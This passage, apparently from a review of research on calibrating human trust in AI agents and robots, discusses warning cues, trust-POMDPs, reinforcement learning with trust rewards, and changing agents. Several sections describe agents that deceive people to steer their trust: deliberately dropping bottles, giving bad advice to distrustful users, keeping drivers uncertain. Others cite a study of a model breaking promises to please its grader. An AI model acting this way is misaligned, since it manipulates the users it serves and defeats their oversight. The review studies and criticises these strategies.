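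The effect on performance is less clear, as the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The written-warning group did score significantly higher on d′, a measure of how well the person and drone together could tell potholes from clear road (0.92, against 0.38 for the group without cues). But switching to manual inspection is enough to explain this gain. Manual inspections during the storm were right about 86% of the time. The written-warning group made 63% of its choices manually, so if the rest were right half the time, it should be right in about 0.63 × 86 + 0.37 × 50 = 73% of cases. The same calculation gives 58% for the group without cues. Both figures are close to the observed accuracy. People may have learned to distrust the drone in a storm, or they may just have obeyed the message.

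Outside the experiment, a designer would have to estimate both success rates, perhaps from the agent's self-assessment and the user's practice trials. Users may also rely on an agent that is less accurate than they are to save effort. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for this by multiplying the user's success rate by a factor below 1.

### A POMDP that chooses the cue

In *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023) designed a program that learns which cue suits each user. It can show a disclaimer, ask the user for more information, or give no cue. They tested it only on simulated users, which they built from the data of 118 people who had looked for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Those people received advice from a scripted recommender that was right 60% of the time, and they changed their answers to follow it in 26% of trials without a cue, 23% with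 a disclaimer and 22% after a request for information.

The program uses signal detection theory to separate a person's readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. H is the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

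d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here d′ measures discrimination and c measures bias. A lower c means that the person accepts advice more readily. (This c is not the confidence in Li and Steyvers' equation.) Someone who accepts 84% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1 and a c of −0.5. Someone who accepts 69% and 31% has the same d′ but a c of 0. The first person is more trusting, but the two are equally good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

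The program treats trust as a hidden state that can be low, moderate or high, and c as an observation of it. Each of the 100 rounds has five steps:

1. The simulated user judges ten test cases while the program shows the current cue.
2. The user judges ten more cases whose correct answers the program knows.
3. The program calculates c from the known cases so far and updates its estimate of the user's trust.
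4. It gives itself a reward between −3 and 3, depending on how much accuracy on the known cases has risen or fallen since the previous round.
5. It updates the expected reward of the cue with a rule adapted from Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and chooses the next cue.

Average accuracy on the test cases was 63% with this program, 58% with no cues and 55% with random cues. Badly chosen cues can therefore be worse than none. But even the best result was only slightly above the 60% that a user could get by accepting every recommendation.

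The simulation also provides little evidence about changing trust over time. Each simulated user's responses depended on the current cue and the case's difficulty, not on earlier rounds. The program may have improved accuracy just by finding the cue that worked best for each user. Real people might get tired of a disclaimer or stop reading it.

### More trust or better judgement

A cue can raise trust without helping people distinguish good advice from bad. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance led people to report more trust, but their behaviour did not match what they reported. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to calibrate behaviour, which is easier to observe than trust.

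Better-calibrated trust may not improve decisions. Henrique and Santos describe experiments by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which showing an AI's confidence improved trust calibration but not performance. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using language-model agents as daily assistants, cites the same work and warns that calibrated trust may not be enough for good teamwork. One possible reason is that knowing an answer is probably wrong does not help much if the person can't find the right one. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at detecting and correcting a system's mistakes, possibly because the extra information overloaded them.

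The best evidence on the other side comes from Li and Steyvers. In their standard condition, the share of right answers that people accepted rose from 72% to 90%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. Applied to these group averages, the formulas above give a rise in d′ from about 0.6 to 2.2 and a change in c from −0.27 to −0.18. People had become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their overall readiness to accept answers had barely changed.

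More trust can also accompany safer behaviour. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a driving study by Khastgir and colleagues in which information about an autonomous vehicle's abilities and limits raised trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle. The information also reduced accidents with the less capable one. A rise in trust alone therefore does not show whether a cue has succeeded or failed.

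Li and Steyvers' participants had two advantages that many users lack: the AI's confidence varied with its chance of being right, and they learned the outcome after every judgement. A disclaimer that appears on every recommendation provides neither. Designers can test whether a cue helps people spot mistakes by measuring H and F with and without it. If both rise and d′ stays the same, the cue has only made people more trusting.

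## Agents that act on a model of their user's trust

Warnings and confidence displays inform the user directly, but an agent can also affect trust through the order in which it does tasks and how well it does them. To use these effects, it needs an estimate of the user's trust and a model of how each action would change that trust. Most such agents plan with a ready-made model, though a few have used reinforcement learning.

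### The trust-POMDP

The table-clearing robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* plans with a model called a trust-POMDP. The model's state consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust, a value from 1 to 7 that is hidden from the robot. At each step, the robot reaches for an object, and the person either takes over or lets the robot continue.

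Trust then changes according to a linear rule with random variation:

new trust ~ Normal(a × old trust + c, σ)

The values of a, c and σ depend on what happened, such as a safely moved bottle or a dropped glass. The researchers estimated them from people's answers to Muir's questionnaire, which they treated as noisy readings of hidden trust. Suppose a is 0.8 and c is 1.4 after a safely moved bottle. On average, a trust level of 2 would then rise to 3, while a level of 4 would rise only to 4.6.

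A second pair of equations predicts whether the person will stay put. Her belief b that the robot will succeed with an object depends on her trust, and her choice depends on the points she expects:

b = S(g × trust + h)

P(stays put) = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

S is the function that turned numbers into probabilities in OPTIMo, and each kind of object has its own g and h. For the wine glass (3 points for success, −9 for failure and 0 for stepping in), letting the robot act pays only if its chance of success is above 75%. The model doesn't assume that people switch sharply at that point:

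| Her belief in success | Stays put for bottle | Stays put for can | Stays put for glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| 100% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The bottom row shows a weakness in the equation. It predicts that someone certain the robot will succeed would still stop it from moving a bottle 27% of the time, because one point is only a weak reason not to intervene.

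The researchers fitted the model to 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and usually failed in another. Including trust improved the log-likelihood only from −156.40 to −153.37. If each kind of object needs two parameters with trust and one without, the two models have practically equal scores on the Akaike information criterion, 318.7 with trust and 318.8 without. The case for modelling trust therefore depends more on whether it helps the robot to plan.

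The robot keeps a probability for each of the seven trust levels. Like other hidden-state models, it updates these probabilities after each choice the person makes and each outcome. The program SARSOP computes in advance which object the robot should reach for, given the remaining objects and these probabilities, to maximise expected total reward with a discount factor of 0.99.

Planning ahead matters because an action with little immediate reward can make a later action more valuable. Suppose a robot never fails and assigns equal probability to its new partner having low or high trust. She lets it move the glass 20% of the time if her trust is low and 90% of the time if it is high. She always lets it move bottles, and each bottle it moves has a 40% chance of raising her trust from low to high.

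glass first: (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) × 3 = 1.65 points

glass after three bottles: (0.108 × 0.2 + 0.892 × 0.9) × 3 = 2.47 points

Moving the bottles first raises the glass's expected value by about half, and the discount takes back only 0.07 of a point.

### Bottles before the glass

The real plan followed the same pattern, with the trust-POMDP robot starting with the three bottles and leaving the glass until last. The researchers compared it with a "myopic" robot, whose model left out trust and which went for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles, in descending order of value. Both robots always succeeded, and neither learned by trial and error.

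The online test had 201 participants, who watched videos and chose when to step in. People paired with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass, and their teams earned significantly more points. In a test with a real robot and 20 people, nobody intervened on the can, people intervened 71% less often on the glass, and the reward was again significantly higher.

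Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots in either test. The researchers suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones. People who let the myopic robot move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust in it, which raised the average enough to make up for those who had stopped it. The trust-POMDP robot seems to have done better mainly because it reached for the glass after trust had risen.

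Neither test shows that the robot needed to estimate each person's trust. A robot with a fixed rule of moving the easiest objects first would also have started with the bottles, but the researchers did not test one. Since both robots always succeeded, every intervention was a mistake. The experiments show a good order of tasks can reduce undertrust, but they provide no evidence about overtrust.

### Failing on purpose

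The researchers studied overtrust by simulating a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot lift the glass was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should have stepped in. But the robot had to reach for every object eventually, and it couldn't speak. Its best plan was to start with the glass, when the person's trust was lowest and they were most likely to step in.

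The plan changed when the researchers let the robot fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot reached for the can first, partly to find out how much the person trusted it. If she stepped in, her trust was probably low already, and the robot had no reason to lower it. If she didn't, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass, to make her more likely to stop it.

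Cutting the bottles' value made this plan much easier to justify. Dropping all three loses 0.9 points, so the plan is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass (0.9 / 7.8). At the bottles' original value, dropping them would lose 3 points, and the required increase would be 38 percentage points.

Across 10,000 simulated runs, the robot that planned to maximise reward averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that planned to maximise trust. The difference was statistically significant and shows that more trust can lead to a worse result when the robot is unreliable. But no real person saw the robot deliberately drop a bottle, and someone who did might have concluded that it was broken and stopped using it.

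### Learning with trust in the reward

Reinforcement learning can find such strategies without computing them from a model in advance. Designers add an estimate of the user's trust to the agent's state, so that the agent can respond to it, or to the agent's reward, so that the agent is rewarded for increasing trust.

Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, did both with an adviser in a business management game. The player makes 12 decisions, such as which manager to hire. Before each one, the adviser can stay silent until asked, mention that it has a suggestion, make the suggestion directly, or take the decision itself. The reward for each step is the sum of three parts:

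- from −20 to 20 for the player's estimated trust, which runs from 1 to 5
- from 0 to 15 for the quality of the decision
- 10 if the step took no longer than average, and otherwise 0

A fast, above-average decision therefore earns 35 points if it leaves trust at 4, but only 15 if it leaves trust at 2.

The trust estimates came from a classifier that Kraus and colleagues trained on ratings from 308 real players. It was far from accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.53, compared with 0.2 for random guessing. They then trained the adviser on 25,000 games with simulated players, using a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. They also tested it with simulated players, in 500 games per strategy. Efficiency here means decision quality divided by decision time.

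| Adviser's strategy | Efficiency | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by reinforcement | 0.359 | 3.10 |
| Always silent until asked | 0.292 | 3.18 |
| Always mentions a suggestion | 0.296 | 3.01 |
| Always suggests directly | 0.302 | 2.97 |
| Always decides itself | 0.389 | 2.46 |
| Fixed rules based on trust and difficulty | 0.318 | 3.14 |

The learned strategy offers a good compromise between efficiency and trust. It was more efficient than every strategy except always deciding, and its trust score did not differ significantly from the two highest. It took over in 25% of steps, even though players trusted an adviser less when it always took over. An adviser trained for trust alone would probably have stayed silent more often.

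Kraus and colleagues did not train a learner without trust, so the comparison can't show how much of the result was due to trust and how much to reinforcement learning in general. The 308 players had also used an adviser that was an expert at the game, so their ratings could show how the manner of giving good advice affects trust, but not how people respond to bad advice. An agent that learns from this classifier therefore can't learn when people should trust it less.

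*Optimising Human Trust in Robots* (Alzahrani and Ahmad, 2025) uses a formula instead of a classifier to estimate trust. The formula, which Alzahrani had developed in studies with people, combines initial trust, trust in the current situation and trust learned from experience. The agent used Q-learning in two simulated games: Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and Battleship. Alzahrani and Ahmad report better task performance and a lower risk of insufficient or extreme trust. No people took part in these games, so the trust levels were the formula's estimates.

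In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Trust Dynamics Prediction Model for Teleoperated Human-Robot Interaction* (Garcia Cardenas and Tapus, 2025), real participants controlled a robot remotely with limited feedback, with spoken guidance from an AI, or with guidance and a live visual display. The reinforcement learning model adapts to trust using task performance and signals such as blink rate, skin response and facial temperature. These signals can also reflect stress.

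### Recommending the opposite

A robot's plan can depend heavily on what it assumes people do when they don't trust it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares two assumptions. In the disuse model, a person who rejects the robot's advice follows their own judgement. In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Psychologists have reported reverse psychology between people, but the paper tests the two models only in simulation.

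In their simulated mission, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends either wearing protective gear or leaving it off. Gear costs time, and going without it is dangerous if there is a threat. With Guo and colleagues' weights, the scores are:

| | Wears gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | −61 | −110 |
| No threat | −50 | −6 |

Trust follows the Beta model, with gains of 10 for a correct recommendation and 20 for a wrong one. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust.

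Suppose the robot is 90% sure there is a threat. Wearing gear then has an expected value of about −60, and going without it about −100. The person's trust in the robot is 0.3, and when she rejects its advice, she does the opposite.

recommend gear: 0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × (−100) = −88

recommend no gear: 0.7 × (−60) + 0.3 × (−100) = −72

The robot can protect its user better by giving bad advice. The advice will probably turn out to be wrong, which lowers her trust further and makes bad advice work better at the next site. Guo and colleagues call this behaviour manipulative. It did not appear under the disuse model, because bad advice can't improve the decisions of someone who ignores it and uses her own judgement.

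Their remedy was to give the robot a bonus whenever its recommendation matched what was at the site. The bonus started at about 30 points, fell to 6 by the fifth site and was almost zero at the last. In the example above, honest advice has a 90% chance of earning the bonus and dishonest advice has a 10% chance. At the first site, honest advice therefore earns an average of 24 more bonus points than dishonest advice, which outweighs the 16 points that dishonest advice gains. By the fifth site the difference in bonus is only 5 points. In the full simulation, the robot usually gave honest advice while several sites remained, but it could still manipulate a distrustful person at the end.

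Guo and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot's assumption is wrong. These are the averages over 10,000 missions with an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 0.33:

| Robot assumes she | She actually | Trust bonus | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | does the opposite | no | −768 | 0.22 |
| does the opposite | does the opposite | yes | −833 | 0.35 |
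| does the opposite | uses her own judgement | no | −809 | 0.22 |
| does the opposite | uses her own judgement | yes | −763 | 0.35 |
| uses her own judgement | uses her own judgement | no | −711 | 0.48 |
| uses her own judgement | does the opposite | no | −878 | 0.48 |

The bonus makes the score 65 points worse when the robot correctly assumes that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told, and 46 points better when that assumption is wrong. A simpler remedy is for the robot to assume that they use their own judgement. Without a bonus, this gives the better average score unless more than about 47% of distrustful people do the opposite. It also leaves their trust more than twice as high. When trust started at 0.67, the choice of assumption mattered less, because the two kinds of people differ only when they reject advice.

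### Teaching people what a robot can do

An agent can try to correct a person's beliefs about its abilities instead of trying to raise their trust. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) designed a robot that does this while learning what its partner wants and can do. Her wants and abilities can be hard to tell apart from her behaviour. If she never picks up a bottle of cleaning fluid, she may not want it, or she may be unable to lift it.

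The hidden part of this robot's state consists of the person's goal, her abilities, and her beliefs about the robot's abilities. An ability is the probability that an action succeeds, which the model estimates from counts of successes and failures. This approach belongs to Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns parts of its model from experience and accounts for its remaining uncertainty when it plans. The robot chooses each action by simulating many possible continuations.

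Besides the task reward, the robot earns a calibration reward for the overlap between the person's estimated belief and the truth:

overlap = min(believed success, true success) + min(believed failure, true failure)

Suppose the person thinks the robot can pick up sweets 80% of the time, but it never can. The overlap is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. If her belief is equivalent to having seen four successes and one failure, five more failures would lower her estimate to 40% and raise the overlap to 0.6. The robot would earn nothing for making her more optimistic.

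The robot can teach her this without breaking anything. Lee and colleagues gave it a gesture in which it hovers above an item it can't pick up. The person has a similar gesture for items she can't pick up.

The robot was tested with 28 people, who each worked with a real robot arm to fill a shopping list that only the person could see. The robot couldn't pick up the sweets, and the person couldn't pick up the cleaning fluid. Some yellow cups had faults visible only under ultraviolet light, and the robot picked a good one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the person. Half the participants worked with this robot, and the rest with one that inferred the shopping list but did not model anyone's abilities.

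Lee and colleagues excluded four people who failed a consistency check. Among the remaining 24, teams with the calibrating robot earned significantly more over the last three of five rounds. People in these teams also reported higher trust at the end (p = 0.037), but trust was one of four survey questions, and the difference would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Answers to the other three, including whether the robot understood what the person could do, did not differ significantly. The two robots differed in several ways, so the calibrating robot's better results may have come from learning about the person rather than teaching them.

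### Influence against trust in traffic

Trust and performance can conflict, which is easy to overlook in cooperative tasks. In traffic, a driver may trust an autonomous car because it always gives way, and then stop letting it merge. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* describes a controller that tries to balance trust and performance in repeated lane changes. The controller plans by simulating candidate movements and was not trained by reinforcement learning.

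The controller estimates the driver's belief φ that the car will yield, from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will give way). It also calculates the entropy H of that belief, which is 1 when the driver has no idea what the car will do and 0 when she is certain. Two costs pull in opposite directions:

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

If the driver is 90% sure that the car will yield, H is 0.47, the influence cost is 0.39 and the trust cost is 0.20. If she has no idea whether it will yield, the influence cost falls to 0.05 and the trust cost rises to 0.93. A car that minimises only the influence cost therefore tries to keep her uncertain. BAIT's adaptive version normally minimises the trust cost. It switches to minimising the influence cost when it has failed in more than 40% of its recent attempts to merge or when φ is above 0.7. In either mode, it rejects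 movements that its simulations rate as too risky.

Thirty people drove against three versions of the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, with 20 merges for each. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the version that minimised only the trust cost, 3 for the adaptive version and 2 for the version that minimised only the influence cost. People gave way to the adaptive version about as readily as to the influence-only version, and trusted it significantly more. But its median trust was still below the middle of the scale, and its median comfort was 4, compared with 5 for the trust-only version. The researchers later ran the adaptive version on a real vehicle, which merged successfully in front of a human driver over repeated encounters.

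The "trust cost" rewards a car for being predictable and seeming likely to yield, but it does not estimate how much the driver trusts the car. The driver's ratings suggest that it works as a rough substitute for such an estimate, though they may partly reflect how pleasant it is when other cars give way.

### Should an agent shape its user's trust?

Several of these agents changed people's trust, or simulated people's trust, as a means to an end. An argument that this is acceptable could run as follows:

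1. The person and the agent want the same result.
2. People sometimes rely on an agent too much or too little, which makes the result worse.
3. Whatever the agent does will affect the person's trust, even if it does not plan for that.
4. The agent can predict these effects well enough to improve the result.
5. An agent may use its effects on trust to improve a result that both of them want.

The agent may therefore choose its actions partly for their effect on trust. Trust changes even when an agent does not consider this effect. The myopic robot, for example, shaped people's trust badly when it reached for the glass first.

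The assumption of a shared goal holds in the table-clearing task, where both partners score the same points. It fails when a car and a driver want the same stretch of road, and it can fail between an organisation and the users it claims to serve. An agent that models trust may use that model to serve whoever set its reward. In the simulation by Balepur and colleagues, the more the humanitarian organisation cared about saving resources, the better it met its own goals and the more of the community's trust it lost. An externally imposed minimum service quota improved fairness and trust in some cases but made the organisation less successful.

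Deception is a problem even when the agent and its user share a goal. A robot that drops bottles on purpose makes the person more likely to save the glass, but it also leads her to believe it can't hold a bottle. If the model represents trust as a single number, this can register as better calibration because her trust has moved closer to the level the robot deserves when handling the glass, even though her belief about bottles has become less accurate.

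One test of whether an agent's influence is acceptable is whether it would still work if the agent explained it. A robot could say it is starting with the bottles so that people can see how it works, and the plan would be just as effective. The hovering gesture is itself an explanation. A robot that gives bad advice so that the person will reject it has to keep its reason secret. Announcing a deliberate drop would also defeat its purpose, since a robot that could announce it could warn the person about the glass instead.

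One fair defence of the table-clearing robot is that it couldn't speak, and that dropping a plastic bottle is better than breaking a wine glass. This doesn't do much to justify deliberate failure in general, because a warning light would be less disruptive than three dropped bottles.

The argument also requires a good model of the user. The trust-POMDP treats staying put as a sign of trust, but a person might stay put because she is looking at her phone. The robot would then drop three bottles to lower the trust of someone who wasn't watching, and she probably wouldn't save the glass either. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, a robot that wrongly assumed reverse psychology earned 98 fewer points per mission and left the person with less than half the trust she would otherwise have had, because it had harmed her confidence in good advice to exploit a habit she didn't have. Such mistakes can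 be hard to notice, because the resulting distrust looks like the distrust the robot expected.

Rewarding an agent for its user's trust may encourage it to appear reliable without being so. An agent can raise its trust estimate by improving its work, hiding its mistakes or doing only easy tasks while someone is watching, and the reward does not distinguish between these. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. It found that later versions more often did what they believed their automated grader rewarded when this conflicted with the wishes of users or developers. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it had learned that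 the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

If the reward includes an estimate of the user's trust, an agent could learn to game that estimate as it could any other grader. Rewarding the agent when the user's beliefs about it are accurate, as Lee and colleagues did, removes its incentive to seem better than it is, but designers must know its true abilities. If a robot wrongly rated its own success with wine glasses at 90%, the reward would encourage it to convince its owner of that figure. The reward also depends on the robot's estimate of what its owner believes, so designers need to ask her what she actually believes, as Lee and colleagues did after every round.

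## Trust in an agent that keeps changing

Some reinforcement learning agents keep learning while people use them, and developers replace other agents' policies every few weeks. In both cases, the agent's past record may no longer match its current behavior. The Beta model can't represent this because it doesn't take the order of events into account.

### Old failures at full weight

Suppose the owner of the cup robot has gains of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, and so little earlier experience that her starting values don't matter. The robot delivers 25 of its first 50 cups safely. Its developers then install a better policy, and it delivers 48 of the next 50.

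| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 trips at 50% | 500 | 1,250 | 0.29 |
| After 50 more trips at 96% | 1,460 | 1,350 | 0.52 |
| If the robot had always succeeded 96% of the time | 960 per 50 trips | 100 per 50 trips | 0.91 |

The owner would have to see about 400 trips with the better policy before her predicted trust reached 0.80. Her trust can also be too high. If the robot had instead dropped from 96% to 50%, the totals would be the same and her trust would again be 0.52, well above the 0.29 that such a robot would normally earn. This is more dangerous because she would keep sending out a robot that breaks half the cups.

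The model predicts that early failures will keep lowering people's trust in an agent even after it has changed. If this is correct, it is a problem for designers, but if people notice the change and adjust their trust, the model needs a way to discount older observations.

### Discounting old experience

The simplest way is to shrink both totals before each new outcome, using a factor d between 0 and 1:

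after a success: new α = d × α + ws, new β = d × β

after a failure: new α = d × α, new β = d × β + wf

With d = 0.95, an outcome keeps 60% of its weight after 10 more trips and 8% after 50. Trust in the improved robot would then reach about 0.84 after the second 50 trips, instead of 0.52. The robot-arm model of Dagdanov and colleagues similarly discounts older experience for each step of a task.

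The drawback of discounting is that trust never settles. With d = 0.95 and a robot whose success rate has always been 90%, α + β levels off at around 460 instead of growing forever. If the robot breaks a cup on its thousandth trip, trust falls from 0.78 to 0.70, whereas without discounting it would fall by only 0.002.

Discounting also gives too little weight to rare events that are still informative. If the robot slips only when someone mops the floor, and the floor is mopped every couple of months, the last slip will count for almost nothing by the next mopping.

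A designer who knows when the policy changed could discount earlier outcomes only at that moment. If the owner kept a tenth of α and β when the update arrived, her trust would reach 0.82 after 50 trips at 96%, and later outcomes would keep their full weight until the next update. But she would have to know about the update and believe that it mattered. An agent that learns continuously also has no single update at which to apply the discount.

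### Reliability that rises or falls

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), participants judged which colour dominated an image, with recommendations from an automated aid. Over the course of 300 trials, the experimenters raised the aid's reliability from 50% to 100% for one group and lowered it from 100% to 50% for another. Trust in the deteriorating aid started high and fell. Trust in the improving aid also fell, and according to an account of the study from Dalhousie University, it kept falling even when the aid had become perfect.

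No choice of gains or discounting could make trust fall in the Beta model during a run of successes, because each success raises trust. The likely explanation is that people didn't see the successes. The experimenters gave no feedback, so when a perfect aid contradicted someone, she could assume the aid was wrong. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone and treats agreement as success. As the aid's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, it will seem to her to rise only from 50% to 70%. This would slow the recovery of trust, but it wouldn't make trust fall. According to the Dalhousie account, people may also have learned early to ignore the aid and never checked whether it had improved.

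In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% and rose to 100%, and trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people should start using an automated system only once it is reliable enough.

Feedback seems an obvious remedy, but it did less than the researchers expected. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the right answer after every trial. Reliability moved in six blocks of 50 trials, in steps of 10 percentage points. Both groups therefore received equally good advice overall, in opposite orders, and the models disagree sharply about where trust should end up:

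| | Aid improves | Aid deteriorates |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model, no discounting | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Beta model, d = 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| What participants reported | Lower throughout, no clear change | Higher throughout, no clear change |

The people who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when it was no better than chance. Order mattered, so the plain Beta model is wrong here. But the early trials seem to have counted for more than the recent ones, which is the opposite of discounting. The participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment did learn from immediate feedback, perhaps because they had only the AI's confidence to go on.

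People's reliance on an automated aid can follow changes in its reliability even when their reported trust does not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people for an answer before and after they saw the aid's recommendation. Among the 80 people analysed, trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid deteriorated. When people disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it deteriorated. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant alone.

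People may have failed to sense the change, rather than sensed it without reporting it. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. They would then give way more often to a better aid even if their opinion of it stayed the same.

### Advisers that seem to learn

When an agent improves steadily, people can judge it by its trend as well as its record. In *How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?*, Brockbank, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked at whether people use that trend. In a video game with 96 rounds, 244 participants placed a paddle on the edge of a circle to catch a ball, after an artificial partner suggested a position. A program generated the suggestions by adding random error to the ball's true landing place, so the partners did not actually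 learn. A reliable partner would have caught about 80% of balls and an unreliable one about 20%. An improving partner went from about 20% to about 80%, and a worsening partner did the reverse.

Once in every 12 rounds, all the partners gave an equally bad suggestion, about 16 degrees off target. Because the advice was equally bad, differences in how far people moved the paddle in those rounds showed what they thought of their partners. People almost fully corrected the suggestions from the unreliable and improving partners. They corrected those from the reliable and worsening partners less, as though they still believed a partner that had once been good.

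The improving and worsening partners were equally accurate on average, so Brockbank and colleagues raise the possibility that people give early rounds more weight, and call for further work to confirm it. This interpretation is complicated by the fact that participants were also learning. Teams caught 56% of balls in the first 12 rounds and 83% in the last 12. Beginners may rely on any partner, and the worsening partner was most accurate while participants were still beginners.

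At the end, participants estimated how often they had intervened and how often they would intervene in another 96 rounds. Those with the worsening partner expected to intervene more, while those with the improving partner expected no change, even though their partner had finished as good as the reliable one. People who expected to intervene more also tended to report less trust (a correlation of −0.51). None of the tally models includes such a forecast, which may matter more than past performance when the agent is learning.

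*The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, a doctoral thesis, also reports that certain first experiences anchor people's behaviour, but describes the resulting overreliance and underreliance as temporary. As participants became familiar with an AI system, they grew more tolerant of its errors, sometimes inappropriately.

The agents in the virtual-reality pilot described earlier did learn from scratch during each five-minute trial. The participant stood in a warm zone to collect heat and had to step out before a cold wind arrived, which happened roughly every 20 seconds. The agent vibrated a hand controller when it predicted the wind. When the winds were regular, one agent gave useful warnings after the second gust, while the other needed six or seven. From about the second or third gust, the participant waited for the fast learner's signal, but he usually left before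 the slow learner's. He wrote that once he trusted the agent, "I can let [my] mind wander". He still used the slow learner's late signals to check his own counting.

The participant's total score did not differ clearly between the agents. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* suggests that learning quickly may do more for trust than learning accurately. The participant knew how both agents worked, so his reactions are a poor guide to a newcomer's. Still, if a designer tunes an agent only for its final accuracy, people could easily give up on it before it becomes accurate.

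### What people infer from watching

People notice a learning agent's success rate, but they also form ideas about its goals and how it improves. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people recordings of real reinforcement learning and asked them what was happening.

Nine people took part in the first experiment, five of whom knew something about reinforcement learning. They watched an agent learn to cross the frozen lake by Q-learning and thought aloud as if they were its teachers. The researchers sorted their remarks into four themes:

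- **Decision making** (50 mentions): how the agent chooses its moves, for example by trying things out or following a system
- **Knowledge** (36): what it has found out, such as which row of tiles to avoid
- **Goals** (23): what it is trying to do
- **Learning mechanisms** (18): how experience changes it

Some of these ideas were wrong. Observers thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. The prompts may have encouraged observers to describe the agent in human terms, since one was a question about what was happening in the agent's brain.

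The second experiment, run online with 34 people, used plainer prompts and added a second kind of agent. A cleaning robot used Q-learning to learn to cross a room, and a robot arm used a neural network to learn to push a box of medicine across a table. Each person saw clips from the early, middle and late stages of both agents' learning and answered questions about every theme. The 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements.

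Observers' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time, and they noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and the arm faster later. By the last clips, they had almost stopped remarking that a robot lacked knowledge. They rated all four themes as relevant at every stage, and more relevant as training progressed. The themes' presence in their answers is weaker evidence, because the questionnaire asked about each theme by name.

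Very few people described the actual mechanism, and only eight answers explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning. Others credited the robots with remembering, reasoning or dividing the room into quadrants. These explanations matter for trust because they can lead people to expect different things from the same improvement. An owner who thinks her robot has understood that water is slippery will expect it to avoid spilled juice. If it has only lowered its estimate for one tile near the sink, it will walk into the juice, and she will have trusted it too much even though she judged its progress correctly.

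### Judging an update

Developers often ask users to accept a new version of an agent, sometimes one that the users' own feedback helped to produce. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) examines whether people can tell when an update has made the agent worse.

They recruited 308 people and analysed 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check. The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls and patches of lava. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2. Lava cost 3 points and each step cost 0.1. Participants learned these values and played a few rounds themselves, then went through five rounds of feedback:

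1. They watched the agent play on one board.
2. They marked the moves they disagreed with and said what it should have done.
3. The program chose a new policy that agreed with as many of their corrections as possible.
4. A demonstration compared the old and new policies side by side.
5. The participant accepted or rejected the new one.

Before each comparison, the researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. The demonstration showed one group the board on which they had given feedback, another group a random board, and a third group the board on which the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and read only that the agent had changed. The program adopted every update for them.

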